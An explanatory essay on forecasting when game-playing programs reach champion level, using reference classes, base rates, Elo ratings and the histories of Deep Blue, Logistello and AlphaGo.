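# Forecasting when programs will master hard games: reference classes and base rates after focused investment

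## What must be settled before forecasting when a machine will win at a game?

Computer programs have played board games since the early 1950s, and researchers have long measured them against the best human players. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) says that machines mastered checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997. Long after 1997, the best programs still lost to amateurs at Go, an ancient Chinese game in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. Go was then a hard game, meaning one at which the best programs are clearly weaker than the best humans at the time of the forecast. A program reaches champion level when it equals or beats the best humans, in a serious match or over many games. Forecasters can use the dates at which programs reached champion level in earlier hard games to predict when they will do so in the next one, but they can draw very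 different answers from those dates.

### Where the count starts

Suppose someone had asked at the start of 2014 when a program would beat the best Go player. That July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) reported in *Go-bot, go* that the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional, but only with a four-stone handicap (a head start of four stones on the board), which put it at the level of a very strong amateur. They believed that programs would eventually match the human masters, but gave no date.

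One way to forecast a date is to take the time programs needed to master other games and count forward from a starting point in the new game. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, found that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts (checkers). Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess, from 1957 to 2006, although the group had no reliable source for the strength of the 1957 program. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, judged that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Counting from 1987, 30 years gives 2017 and 49 years gives 2036. Counting from the first Go program, in 1968, makes both dates 19 years earlier, 1998 and 2017.

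For much of that time, few people worked on the problem, their machines were slow, and some of them had other aims. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the best-known early checkers program, cared more about making a program that learned than about beating champions. A second forecaster might therefore count only from the start of a focused project, meaning a sustained effort by a dedicated team or person whose main aim is top-level play at one game. One example is the Chinook project at the University of Alberta, which took up checkers in 1989 and held the world man-machine title five years later. The chess project that led to IBM's Deep Blue took about twelve years, including the years before the team joined IBM. A Go project that began in January 2014 and took five to twelve years would have succeeded between 2019 and 2026.

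This second clock starts only when somebody begins a project, so a forecaster in January 2014 had to guess when that would be. DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached champion level in 2016, about two years after a large team took up Go and sooner than either checkers or chess would have suggested.

### Reasoning from past cases

Both forecasters used a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with a new one. For a Go project, the class might consist of the checkers, chess and Othello projects. The base rate is how often, or how soon, the outcome occurred within the class. If three of four earlier projects had reached champion level, the base rate of success would be 75 percent. Taking the outside view means forecasting from that record and setting aside the details of the new case. For example, a forecaster might predict that a Go project will take five to twelve years because checkers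 and chess took that long, without considering how Go programs choose their moves.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to illustrate the idea with a failure of his own, which Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but had not used it. The team carried on regardless and finished eight years later.

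Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the lesson into a procedure. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. He wants the class to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison. It is hard to meet both conditions for games, where a narrow class may hold three or four projects. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes outside all precedent. The mastery of Go in two years was such an outcome for forecasters whose precedents had taken five to twelve years.

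The forecaster must also choose a reference class. *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (Conversable Economist, 2023) reproduces an interview in which Kahneman advised using more than one. If the statistics from the different classes agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they conflict, the forecaster needs to think further. The 2014 question about Go required that further thought.

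The hazard rate is the chance per year that the outcome occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A Go project with a constant hazard rate of 10 percent has a 10 percent chance of reaching champion level in its first year and, if it fails, the same chance in its second. Its chance of success within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

A censored case is one that had not succeeded when observation stopped, so only its minimum duration is known. Fuego, a Go program from the University of Alberta, was already playing professionals in 2009 and was still short of champion level on the full board in mid-2014. If it counts as a focused project, an observer in 2014 knew only that it needed more than five years. Dropping such cases because they have no end date would leave only the successes, making projects in general look faster and more likely to succeed than they are.

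### Measuring strength

Dates of victory are coarse evidence. Chess players have something finer in the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which a difference in points gives an expected score. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a player who is 200 points stronger, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76 percent, which leaves 24 percent for the weaker player. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same two figures for any difference from 198 to 206 points. FIDE uses a printed table, and its older handbook page *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to that table. When the Chinook team retired its checkers program from human competition in 1997, the program was rated about 200 points above the highest-rated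 human, so it could have expected to score roughly 76 percent in a match against that player.

An expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who wins 60 games out of 100, draws 32 and loses eight also scores 76 percent. The rating scale has no natural zero, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. Ratings from two groups of players are therefore comparable only if games connect the groups, directly or through common opponents.

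Ratings also make trend extrapolation possible, which means using a measured rate of improvement to estimate when programs will reach a target. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) give the best-known example in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and projected that a program would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

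### Four things "win" can mean

Gruetzemacher and colleagues hold that a forecasting target usually needs to be well specified, and open to unambiguous evaluation, to be of value. Kahneman thought he had got this right when he asked his curriculum team when they would hand a completed textbook to the Ministry of Education, an event that either happens or does not. "When will a program beat the best Go player?" does not meet this standard, partly because it leaves out the size of the board. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that on 22 August 2009 Fuego defeated Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, without a handicap on a 9 by 9 board, the size on which beginners learn. A careless judge could have counted the question as resolved that day, although almost five years later the best programs still played only like very strong amateurs on the full board.

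Even on the full board, forecasts conflate at least four targets. The easiest to observe is victory in one exhibition match. Deep Blue did this in chess in May 1997, beating Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 with two wins, three draws and one loss. If two equal players draw half their games, each will win about 39 percent of six-game matches. A player rated 50 points lower than the opponent would win about 21 percent. Deep Blue may well have been stronger than Kasparov, but six games were too few to establish it.

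A stricter question is when a program will be reliably stronger than every human. AI Impacts treated this separately from the match victory in chess. By its reading of the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006, nine years after that victory. The program Rybka 1.2 was then rated 2902, against Kasparov's 2851, and the gap of 51 points implies an expected score of 57 percent for the machine. The date is uncertain because the Swedish ratings are based largely on games between programs, while Kasparov earned his rating against people. A modest mismatch between the two scales would shift the date by a year or more.

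A forecast must also specify the hardware the program may use. Deep Blue ran on 30 processors with hundreds of purpose-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, and nobody could buy one. Rybka was a commercial program for personal computers, so in chess a machine rating above every human's and superiority on ordinary hardware arrived together. In another game, a supercomputer might reach that level years before a desktop machine does. The rules of computer Go tournaments in the 1990s admitted only programs running on commercially available single-processor machines.

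The last target is to solve the game, which means establishing the result of perfect play from the opening position, regardless of how well humans play. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished this from superiority over people in their 2014 survey, where they rated computer play at checkers "perfect" and computer play at chess and Othello only "superhuman". Checkers programs had overtaken the human champions by 1994, and Schaeffer's team announced a solution to the game in 2007. Chess has about 10^45 possible positions, compared with 10^20 for checkers, and nobody was close to solving it in 2014. Researchers can also solve a game without a famous match against a champion beforehand, as they did with Connect Four in 1988.

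The definition of champion level can be met by winning a serious match or by being superior over many games, so a forecaster has to say which one counts, and the choice changes the data. If the target is winning a match, the Deep Blue project succeeded after twelve years. If the target is a demonstrated lead over every human, the project is a censored case, because IBM retired the machine after the match and nobody measured its strength over many games. The chess success would then date from 2006 and belong to a different program with a different history.

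### Search and evaluation

A classical game program has two parts, search and evaluation. Search builds a tree of the legal moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on, as far as time and memory allow. The tree seldom reaches the end of the game, so the program also has to evaluate the unfinished positions where the branches stop. In chess, a fairly simple formula does this by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stand.

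The program then works backward from those numbers. Suppose move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5 to the program, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. A good opponent will answer A with the reply worth −5 and B with the reply worth 0, so the program plays B. If it has already found that B guarantees 0, it can stop examining replies to A once it finds the one worth −5. This shortcut, called pruning, lets the program search much deeper in the same time. A faster machine also lets it search deeper.

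How well this works depends on the game. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a player has roughly 40 possible moves per turn in chess and more than 250 in Go. Without pruning, a search four moves deep (two by each side) covers about 2.6 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Researchers measure the difficulty of a whole game by its game-tree complexity, an estimate of how many positions a search must examine to settle the value of the opening position. The mathematician Claude Shannon allowed about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves in chess and 40 such pairs in a game, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120. This is far more than the 10^45 possible positions because many sequences of moves lead to the same position.

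Schaeffer and colleagues judged evaluation to be the bigger obstacle in Go. A single stone has little value by itself, so a position's value depends on which groups of stones will survive. Human masters judge this from long experience, which programmers could not turn into a formula. From about 2005, programmers stopped trying and turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random legal moves from a position to the end of the game, many thousands of times, and uses the share of wins as the position's value. If random play wins 73 percent of the time after one move and 54 percent after another, the program favors the first, provided it has tried both often enough. Go programs improved dramatically once they adopted the method, but Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had slowed by 2014.

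## How did chess and Othello programs reach champion level?

Programs reached champion level at chess in May 1997 and at Othello that August. Both combined search with evaluation. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and recalls that the chess, checkers and Othello programs of his student days all used it. The chess team succeeded mainly by building faster machines. The Othello program was largely one man's work and ran on an ordinary PC, and its strength came mostly from better evaluation and a more selective search.

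### Chess from 1950 to Deep Blue

Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could play chess by looking ahead and evaluating positions. In 1951 Alan Turing had no computer that could run his own chess program, so he carried out its calculations by hand and lost to a weak player. According to *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000), early researchers expected that a program would have to reason like a person to beat the world champion. Programs that imitated human thinking generally played badly. In the 1970s, after the success of Chess 4.5 from Northwestern University, programmers turned to full-width search, which considers every legal move down to a given depth except those that pruning shows to be irrelevant.

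After Ken Thompson of Bell Labs linked search depth to playing strength in 1982, chess programming became largely a contest to build faster machines. The Northwestern programs had won their first major tournaments on one of the most powerful Control Data computers. In the early 1980s, Belle, which Thompson and Joe Condon built from ten large circuit boards, became the first program to earn the US master title. Cray Blitz followed in 1983 and 1984, running on a Cray supercomputer, and then HiTech in 1985 and 1986, using 64 special-purpose chips, one for each square of the board.

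The project that led to Deep Blue started at a university in about 1985. Its designers fitted the work of HiTech's 64 chips onto a single chip that handled the whole board, and built ChipTest, Deep Thought and Deep Blue in turn. In the late 1980s one of the early machines beat a grandmaster in a strong tournament and tied for first place, ahead of a former world champion. Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, then played two exhibition games against the program in 1989 and won both easily.

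The team moved to IBM at about that time and spent the next seven years on a better machine. They designed a new chip that could run part of the search by itself, and they improved the software. In 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match against Kasparov, but he won the match with three wins and two draws. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. By then the project had lasted twelve years, eight of them at IBM. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joe Hoane were the principal scientists. They worked with other full-time colleagues and grandmaster advisers, and they used IBM's computers.

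Each of the final chips examined more than two million positions a second. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need about 40,000 instructions to evaluate one position as the chip did, so a single chip matched a machine running at roughly 100 billion instructions a second. Deep Blue had 480 of these chips, up to 16 for each of its 30 processors. Together the chips could have examined about a billion positions a second, but in practice they examined about 200 million, while Kasparov considered perhaps two. Pruning caused much of the shortfall, because it relies on results from moves already examined, and chips working on several moves at once do not yet have those results.

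### Early Othello programs and their reputations

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's color, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Nobody can flip a disc in a corner, so corners are valuable.

Paul Rosenbloom's program IAGO, which he described in 1982, dominated the other Othello programs of its time. It played only two games against world-class humans and lost both. Rosenbloom still judged that it had world-championship strength, because it predicted 59 percent of the moves that human experts played. This was weak evidence, because a player makes about 30 moves in a game, and a program with that rate of agreement would differ from the experts on about 12 of them. Some of those moves may be just as good, but a single bad one can give away a corner.

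By 1990 Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan had a much stronger program, BILL. It searched deeply, looked up parts of its evaluation in precomputed tables, and used a statistical method to combine features of a position into one number. It beat IAGO in every test game and won its one game against Brian Rose, then the highest-rated American player. Lee and Mahajan concluded that BILL was one of the best Othello players in the world, and possibly the best.

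Michael Buro, who wrote the later program Logistello, tested that reputation before Logistello played the world champion in 1997. He ran BILL on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro PC in five-minute games against versions of Logistello restricted to various search depths. BILL searched eight to nine plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) but was only about as strong as Logistello searching three plies ahead, which Buro rated as mediocre by the human standards of 1997. On the machines of 1990, BILL would have searched less deeply.

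Buro suggested that either human players had improved considerably over the decade or the programmers had overestimated their programs because they relied on poor methods. His test cannot separate these explanations because it did not measure how well people played in 1990, but the original evidence points toward the second. Between them, IAGO and BILL had played three games against leading humans and won one. BILL's perfect record against IAGO showed only that BILL was the better of the two programs.

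A developer's announcement is therefore a poor record of when a program mastered a game. A forecaster who took the claims at face value would have recorded Othello as a success in 1982 or 1990, seven to fifteen years before a program beat a world champion in a match. The forecaster might also have concluded that no further effort was needed, when much of the work remained.

### How Logistello learned to evaluate a position

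*LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002) dates Buro's first experiments to 1991 and his work on the program to 1992 to 1998. At the time, the programmers behind the best game programs usually decided for themselves which features of a position mattered and how much weight each should have. Buro wanted to set the weights statistically. *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* describes an early version in which he fitted them by logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a result such as a win. This produced a better player than the two other statistical methods he tried.

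The version that played the champion covered the board with overlapping patterns of squares. The patterns had 11 shapes, including diagonal lines and the block of nine squares in each corner, and they fit on the board in 46 places. Each square is black, white or empty, so a block of nine squares can have 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. The program kept a table with a weight for each arrangement. To evaluate a position, it added the weights for the arrangements in all 46 places, and the total was an estimate of the final difference in discs. If the four corner blocks had weights of 1.2, 0.3, −1.0 and −2.5, for example, they would contribute −2.0 to the total.

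The value of an arrangement changes during a game, so Buro distinguished 13 stages and gave each its own weights. *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* puts the total number of weights at about 1.5 million, although his 2000 article gives 1.2 million. He fitted them to scores for about eleven million positions, most of them from games that Logistello had played against itself. Near the end of a game, the computer could search every remaining move and find the exact result of best play, but the scores for earlier positions were approximate. Buro also advised against training only on games between experts, because they seldom give up a corner for nothing, and a program that never saw this mistake would have little evidence of what a corner is worth.

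Buro's program fitted the weights by linear regression, which means choosing them to minimize the sum of (r − e)^2 over all the positions, where r is a position's score and e is the program's estimate of it. The program started with every weight at zero, then calculated the errors and moved each weight a little in the direction that reduced them. It repeated these two steps 250 times, which took about 30 hours on a single PC.

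A small example shows why it helps to fit all the weights together. Suppose pattern A appears alone in a position with a score of +6, and A and B appear together in a position with a score of +2. If each pattern's weight is the average score of the positions containing it, A gets 4 and B gets 2. Adding the weights then gives estimates of 4 for the first position and 6 for the second, both of which are wrong. Regression gives A a weight of 6 and B a weight of −4, which fits both scores exactly. B lowers the score, and its average was positive only because it appeared with A.

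Until March 1997 Logistello estimated the values of its patterns separately, which led to errors of this kind. Buro played the old and new versions against each other in series of 140 games. The old version scored 26 percent when both searched eight plies ahead, and 51 percent when it searched ten plies against the new version's eight. Buro equated the improvement with searching two plies deeper, or with using a computer about ten times as fast. The advantage was smaller in shallow searches, where one extra ply roughly made up for the older evaluation.

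He had already improved the search in 1994 with ProbCut, which uses a shallow search to predict the result of a deep one. Suppose the prediction has a typical error (one standard deviation) of four discs, and the program already has a move worth +2. If a shallow search values another move at −6, a deep search would have to raise that figure by eight discs, or two standard deviations, for the move to be as good. With normally distributed errors, this happens about 2 percent of the time. The first version of ProbCut abandoned a line at 1.5 standard deviations, so it would drop this move and spend the time on better ones. Buro's 1996 refinement, Multi-ProbCut, scored about 80 percent against full-width search when both had equal time. Full-width search needed 25 times as long to match it.

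### The match against Murakami

Logistello's opponent in August 1997 was Takeshi Murakami, a 32-year-old English teacher from Tokyo. According to *About the players*, a page for the match, he had played since 1981 and had won the all-Japan championship and the world championship in 1996. They played six games over four days at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, where Buro worked, and each side had two hours per game. Logistello won all six games, according to *Othello man machine match*, which Althoefer (1997) posted in an online discussion group. The scores were 48–16, 48–16, 38–26, 55–9, 38–26 and 37–27, a total of 264 discs to 120.

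The 6–0 result was better evidence of superiority than Deep Blue's narrow win. If two players are equal and never draw, a given player has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games. But a program with a 61 percent chance of winning each game would win 6–0 about 5 percent of the time, so the match alone shows with 95 percent confidence only that the program was at least about 75 Elo points stronger.

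Programmers already believed the lead was far larger. In the same online discussion, Jay Scott wrote that he would have been surprised if Murakami had won a single game. He compared the gap between the best programs and the best humans to the gap between Kasparov and a player rated 2000, which is about 800 points and corresponds to an expected score of 99 percent for the stronger player. Scott gave no measurements to support the comparison. Althoefer agreed with him but thought the match worthwhile, because several strong human players had claimed until then that they would beat the machine in fair conditions with money at stake.

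Programs had therefore probably overtaken humans some time before the match. They may not have done so by 1994, when *Tournament Results*, a page from Logistello's website, records that the human player Colin Springer tied with the program for second place in an open internet tournament. Each scored four points out of five, which is too little play to settle the matter. Nobody organized a proper test until 1997, and Logistello might have passed one a year or two earlier. Solving Othello took much longer. Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported a proof by a researcher named Takizawa that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

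### Hardware, borrowed methods and people's time

The organizers of the Othello match compared it with Kasparov's match in *Frequently asked questions about the match*, the source of several figures below.

| | Deep Blue | Logistello |
|---|---|---|
| Time from start of project to victory | 12 years | 5 to 6 years |
| People | several full-time staff | largely one |
| Computer | 30 processors, 480 chess chips | one PC |
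| Positions examined per second | 200 million | 160,000 |
| Average choice of moves per turn | about 35 | about 10 |
| Prize money | $1.1 million | $4,000 |
| Result | 3.5–2.5 | 6–0 |

Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Logistello, but both programs searched to about the same depth, 13 plies or a little more before special extensions. Nearly all of Deep Blue's extra speed went to covering the greater choice of moves in chess. With perfect pruning, a 12-ply search examines about 2 × 35^6 positions in chess (3.7 billion) and about 2 × 10^6 in Othello (two million). Deep Blue would have needed about 18 seconds for its search and Logistello about 13 seconds.

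Logistello also had an easier standard to meet than chess programs did. A single move in Othello can change much of the board, which makes it hard for people, but not computers, to work out positions several moves ahead. Chess also has far more players than Othello, and the best of them are professionals. A forecaster who compares games has to consider how strong the best humans are as well as how hard the game is for a machine.

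Faster hardware contributed surprisingly little during Logistello's development. The program examined about 16,000 positions a second in 1993 and 160,000 on a PC like the one it used against Murakami in 1997. *Tournament Results* lists rough speeds for the machines, which put the 1997 PC at 3.5 times the speed of the 1993 workstation. More efficient programming must account for the rest of the tenfold increase, a factor of about three. Buro's better evaluation was worth another factor of ten, and Multi-ProbCut was worth 25. These two figures come from separate experiments and may overlap, so they cannot be multiplied, but either alone exceeds the gain from hardware.

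At the 1995 tournament in Paderborn, Logistello won all 13 of its games. The program Keyano finished third with eight points, although it ran on eight processors and had about nine times Logistello's computing power.

Both projects drew heavily on earlier work. Buro could use pruning and related search techniques that programmers had refined for decades, mostly for chess. Others had also used regression before him. The Chess Programming Wiki mentions its use in chess by Thomas Nitsche in 1982 and later by the Deep Thought team, as well as a 1984 master's thesis on Othello. Arthur Samuel had adjusted weights automatically in his checkers program in the 1950s. Earlier Othello programs had looked up edge patterns in tables, and Buro extended this method to other parts of the board. Counting only his five or six years of work from 1991 therefore leaves out the decades of earlier work he relied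 on.

The projects differed most in labor. Three scientists worked on Deep Blue for eight years, which makes 24 person-years, about four times Buro's total. This crude count leaves out the support staff and the university years. Neither total would have seemed extravagant to a large company. Before 1985, computer chess lacked fast, cheap chips at least as much as it lacked people.

### Did the effort cause the progress?

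These histories suggest that rapid progress follows focused effort. Chess programs took 47 years to beat the world champion, and the project that succeeded took up the last 12. In Othello, Logistello beat the world champion after about six years of work, which the earlier programs IAGO and BILL had not done.

The earlier decades of chess fit the rule less well, because people were working hard then too. The builders of Belle and HiTech designed special hardware to play chess as strongly as possible, and the Northwestern and Cray Blitz teams used some of the fastest computers of their day, but none of their programs reached champion level. If all four count as focused projects, chess has four failures and one success. Their work was useful, since Deep Blue's designers built on the same approach, but dedicated work was not enough on the hardware of the time.

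Faster hardware could also explain what looks like an effect of focused investment. Work began on Deep Blue in about 1985, on the checkers program Chinook in 1989 and on Logistello in 1991, but all three reached champion level between 1994 and 1997. They would be expected to cluster like this if computers became fast enough for this style of program in the mid-1990s. With only three cases, though, the clustering could easily be a coincidence.

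Buro's experiments are the best evidence that effort mattered, because they compare versions of a program on equal hardware. A change to the evaluation was equivalent to a tenfold speedup, and two rounds of work on the search were equivalent to a 25-fold speedup. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would take five years to produce the first gain and seven to produce the second. The experiments do not show that Logistello needed both gains to beat Murakami, since it won by such a wide margin that an older version might also have won.

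Deep Blue's special chips clearly brought forward the victory in chess. Buro estimated in 2000 that a program still needed hardware equal to about 2,000 ordinary PCs to compete with the human champion. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, a single PC would have taken about 16 years to close that gap. But a PC program passed the top human rating in 2006, only six years later, so either the estimate was too high or better software made up much of the difference. Without Deep Blue, a machine would probably have beaten the champion within another nine years, and perhaps sooner, since winning one match is easier than taking the lead in the ratings.

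Othello had a closer substitute in the rival program Hannibal, which finished first in four of the six tournaments before Logistello's last, on computers that Buro rated as slower than his own. Hannibal might well have beaten Murakami too. This does not make Buro's effort redundant, because he had published his methods and other developers could use them. When he retired Logistello in January 1998, he credited the recent advances in computer Othello to competition and open discussion among the developers of the best programs. A forecaster who looks for a single dedicated team could miss this kind of progress.

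Effort may have arrived because success was already near. IBM hired the chess team at about the time the team's machine was finishing ahead of a former world champion. If that machine had played badly, IBM might never have paid for Deep Blue, and the project would not appear in lists of successes. Buro started soon after BILL was claimed to be world-class. But people are poor judges of how near success is. IAGO looked close to champion level in 1982, yet Othello programs took another 15 years to reach it, so promising results can attract effort well before a problem is nearly solved.

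An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose that 50 of 100 hard games are promising and 50 are not. Over ten years, a program has a 60 percent chance of mastering a promising game with a focused project and a 30 percent chance without one. For an unpromising game, the chances are 10 and 5 percent. Effort therefore doubles the chance of success in every game. If teams take up 40 promising games and 10 unpromising ones, programs will on average master 25 of those 50 games, compared with 5 of the 50 neglected games. Effort will then appear to multiply the chance of success by five.

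In this example, a forecaster who sees a team choose its own game can reasonably start from the 50 percent success rate of past projects. If a sponsor picks a game at random and pays for the same effort, the chance of success is 35 percent, the average of 60 and 10 percent.

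## Why did Go change so quickly after DeepMind took it up?

Go had attracted far less effort than chess before DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, took it up. Chess programmers had been using supercomputers and special chips since around 1980, while most Go programmers worked alone or in small groups on ordinary machines. Tournaments in the 1990s did not admit programs that ran on larger machines, so Go programmers had little reason to use them. Several companies sold Go programs and had little reason to reveal their methods to competitors. Japan's Fifth Generation computing programme included some work on Go, but nobody had run a Go project on the scale of Deep Blue. Professionals could beat the programs of that era even after giving them a head start of ten stones or more.

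Monte Carlo tree search then brought rapid improvement. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, developed it for Go in 2006, and others soon refined it. In this method, the results of random games also determine how the search tree grows. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, the program follows a path through the tree built so far and plays a random game from its end. It then adds the result to the record of every position on the path and adds a new position to the tree.

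Suppose the program has tried move A three times and won twice, and move B once and lost. It has to divide its next trials between A, which looks better, and B, which it has barely tested. When its time runs out, it normally plays the move with the most wins, so it would choose a move that had won 65,000 of 100,000 trials over one that had won seven of ten.

The program MoGo used this method to reach human master level on the small 9 by 9 board. Programmers also learned to make the random moves less random, for example by favoring moves that save stones from capture. But David Silver, who worked on MoGo as a doctoral student and later led the AlphaGo team, recalls in *David Silver*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that no amount of effort got programs of this kind past strong amateur level on the full board.

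### A small trial, then a large project

Accounts of when DeepMind's project began differ by about a year. *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) gives Google's date of 2013, when Silver and a colleague, Aja Huang, started work. Silver told Hurley that the team spent about two years on the project before its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, which suggests it began in early 2014. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who joined in 2014, also considered the project two years old in February 2016. *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* (Haikara, 2016) reports Maddison's account that the project began on a small scale and grew to an industrial one.

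The project started small because it tested one idea. In 2012 a neural network had won a major image-recognition competition, and Silver wanted to know whether one could also judge a pattern of stones. Like Logistello's evaluation, a neural network contains weights that a computer adjusts to reduce errors. But it combines them through many layers, so it can respond to arrangements that no programmer specified. Silver says in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* that he decided it would be time to accelerate the project if a network that chose moves from the board position alone could play as well as an amateur of dan rank (the grades for strong players).

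*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, December 2014) described a 12-layer network trained on professional games. It predicted the expert's move in 55 percent of positions, as often as a strong amateur did. Such a figure proves little by itself, as IAGO's case in Othello had shown, but Maddison and colleagues also had the network play. With no search, it beat the older program GNU Go in 97 percent of games and played about evenly with a leading Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move.

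Silver had also bet that a network without search could beat a dan-level player who had joined the team, and he won. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, then decided to bring in more people. DeepMind enlarged the project only after a small trial had gone well, much as IBM had hired a chess team whose machine was already strong.

The length of the project depends on which of these events counts as its start. The time from the first trial to the match against Lee was between two and a little over three years. If the expansion came at about the time of the December 2014 paper, the larger project took only about 15 months. These figures leave out what the researchers already knew. Silver had worked on computer Go for more than a decade. The University of Alberta's *Deep minds master the game of Go* points out that he and Huang had both been in the department there that produced Chinook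 and Fuego.

Hurley puts the core team at about 12 people at its largest, although a 2016 estimate was 15 to 20. Over two years, 12 people would work 24 person-years and 20 people would work 40, but both totals are too high for the core team because it began with two or three members. DeepMind therefore used broadly as much skilled labor as the 24 person-years of Deep Blue's principal scientists at IBM, but in about a quarter of the time.

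### What AlphaGo added to the search

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network predicts the next move, and the program uses these predictions to decide which moves to search. If a network could reduce 250 legal moves to ten serious candidates at each turn, a search four moves deep would cover 10,000 positions instead of 3.9 billion. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program relies less on playing games out to the end.

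According to Silver and Hassabis, the policy network first trained on 30 million moves from human games until it could predict the human move 57 percent of the time. It then played thousands of games against other versions of itself, and training reinforced choices that led to wins and weakened those that led to losses. The team used these games to train the value network, which let them evaluate Go positions from game results, without a handwritten formula.

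The team also used far more hardware than earlier Go programmers. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to running neural networks. A much smaller version, on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against the other leading programs. By the Elo formula, that 99.8 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 points. This estimate is rough because it depends on a single loss and pools several opponents.

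### The matches

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional of modest rank, and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played, which allowed less time per move. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016.

In March, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. It won four of the five games, losing only the fourth. A player has a 19 percent chance of winning at least four of five games against an equal opponent, so the score did not prove that AlphaGo was stronger. Silver had predicted 4–1 because in about one game in five the program misjudged a position and kept misjudging it for dozens of moves. This happened in the fourth game after Lee played a move the program had rated as unlikely.

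Later results removed the doubt. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an improved version of AlphaGo called Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. At 95 percent confidence, its chance of winning each game was at least 95 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 500 Elo points over those opponents. Online games are usually quicker than match games, which favors a machine. But in May 2017 Master also won all three games of a formal match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

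Go programs reached champion level in March 2016 if one serious match is enough, or in January 2017 if the standard is superiority over many games. The gap is ten months, compared with nine years in chess, because DeepMind kept improving its program after the 2016 match.

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It learned only from games against itself, with no human games. After three days of training it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, and after 40 days it had passed every earlier version. That December, AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

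### Brundage's adjustment for hardware, data and effort

The day before the Lee match, the researcher Miles Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of AlphaGo's lead came from better methods. He thought a fair comparison had to account for its hardware, its data and the number of people who worked on it.

DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, and its rating ranged from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. The weakest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs, and Brundage suspected that the newest Zen might have caught up with it. He could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while the largest AlphaGo used about 53 times as many and 280 GPUs. He concluded that AlphaGo would have some advantage on equal hardware, but much less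 than the published comparison suggested.

Brundage also used the hardware tests to forecast the match. The tests gave AlphaGo two seconds per move, but it would have minutes per move against Lee. He extended the curve to the equivalent of five minutes per move, which put the program at about 3500, roughly Lee's rating, before any improvement to its methods. DeepMind had also been improving the methods, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. His projection assumed that extra computing would keep producing similar gains, and he acknowledged that it might not.

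The one-GPU comparison may undervalue the new methods. A program that depends on neural networks plays much worse with little hardware to run them on, while Crazy Stone used no GPUs at all. As Brundage noted, the policy network also beat the best existing programs without any search, so AlphaGo had advantages beyond the number of positions it could examine. Stronger evidence came in 2017, when Master beat Ke Jie on a single machine with four of Google's own neural-network chips. By then DeepMind no longer needed a large cluster to play at champion level, although training still took a great deal of computing.

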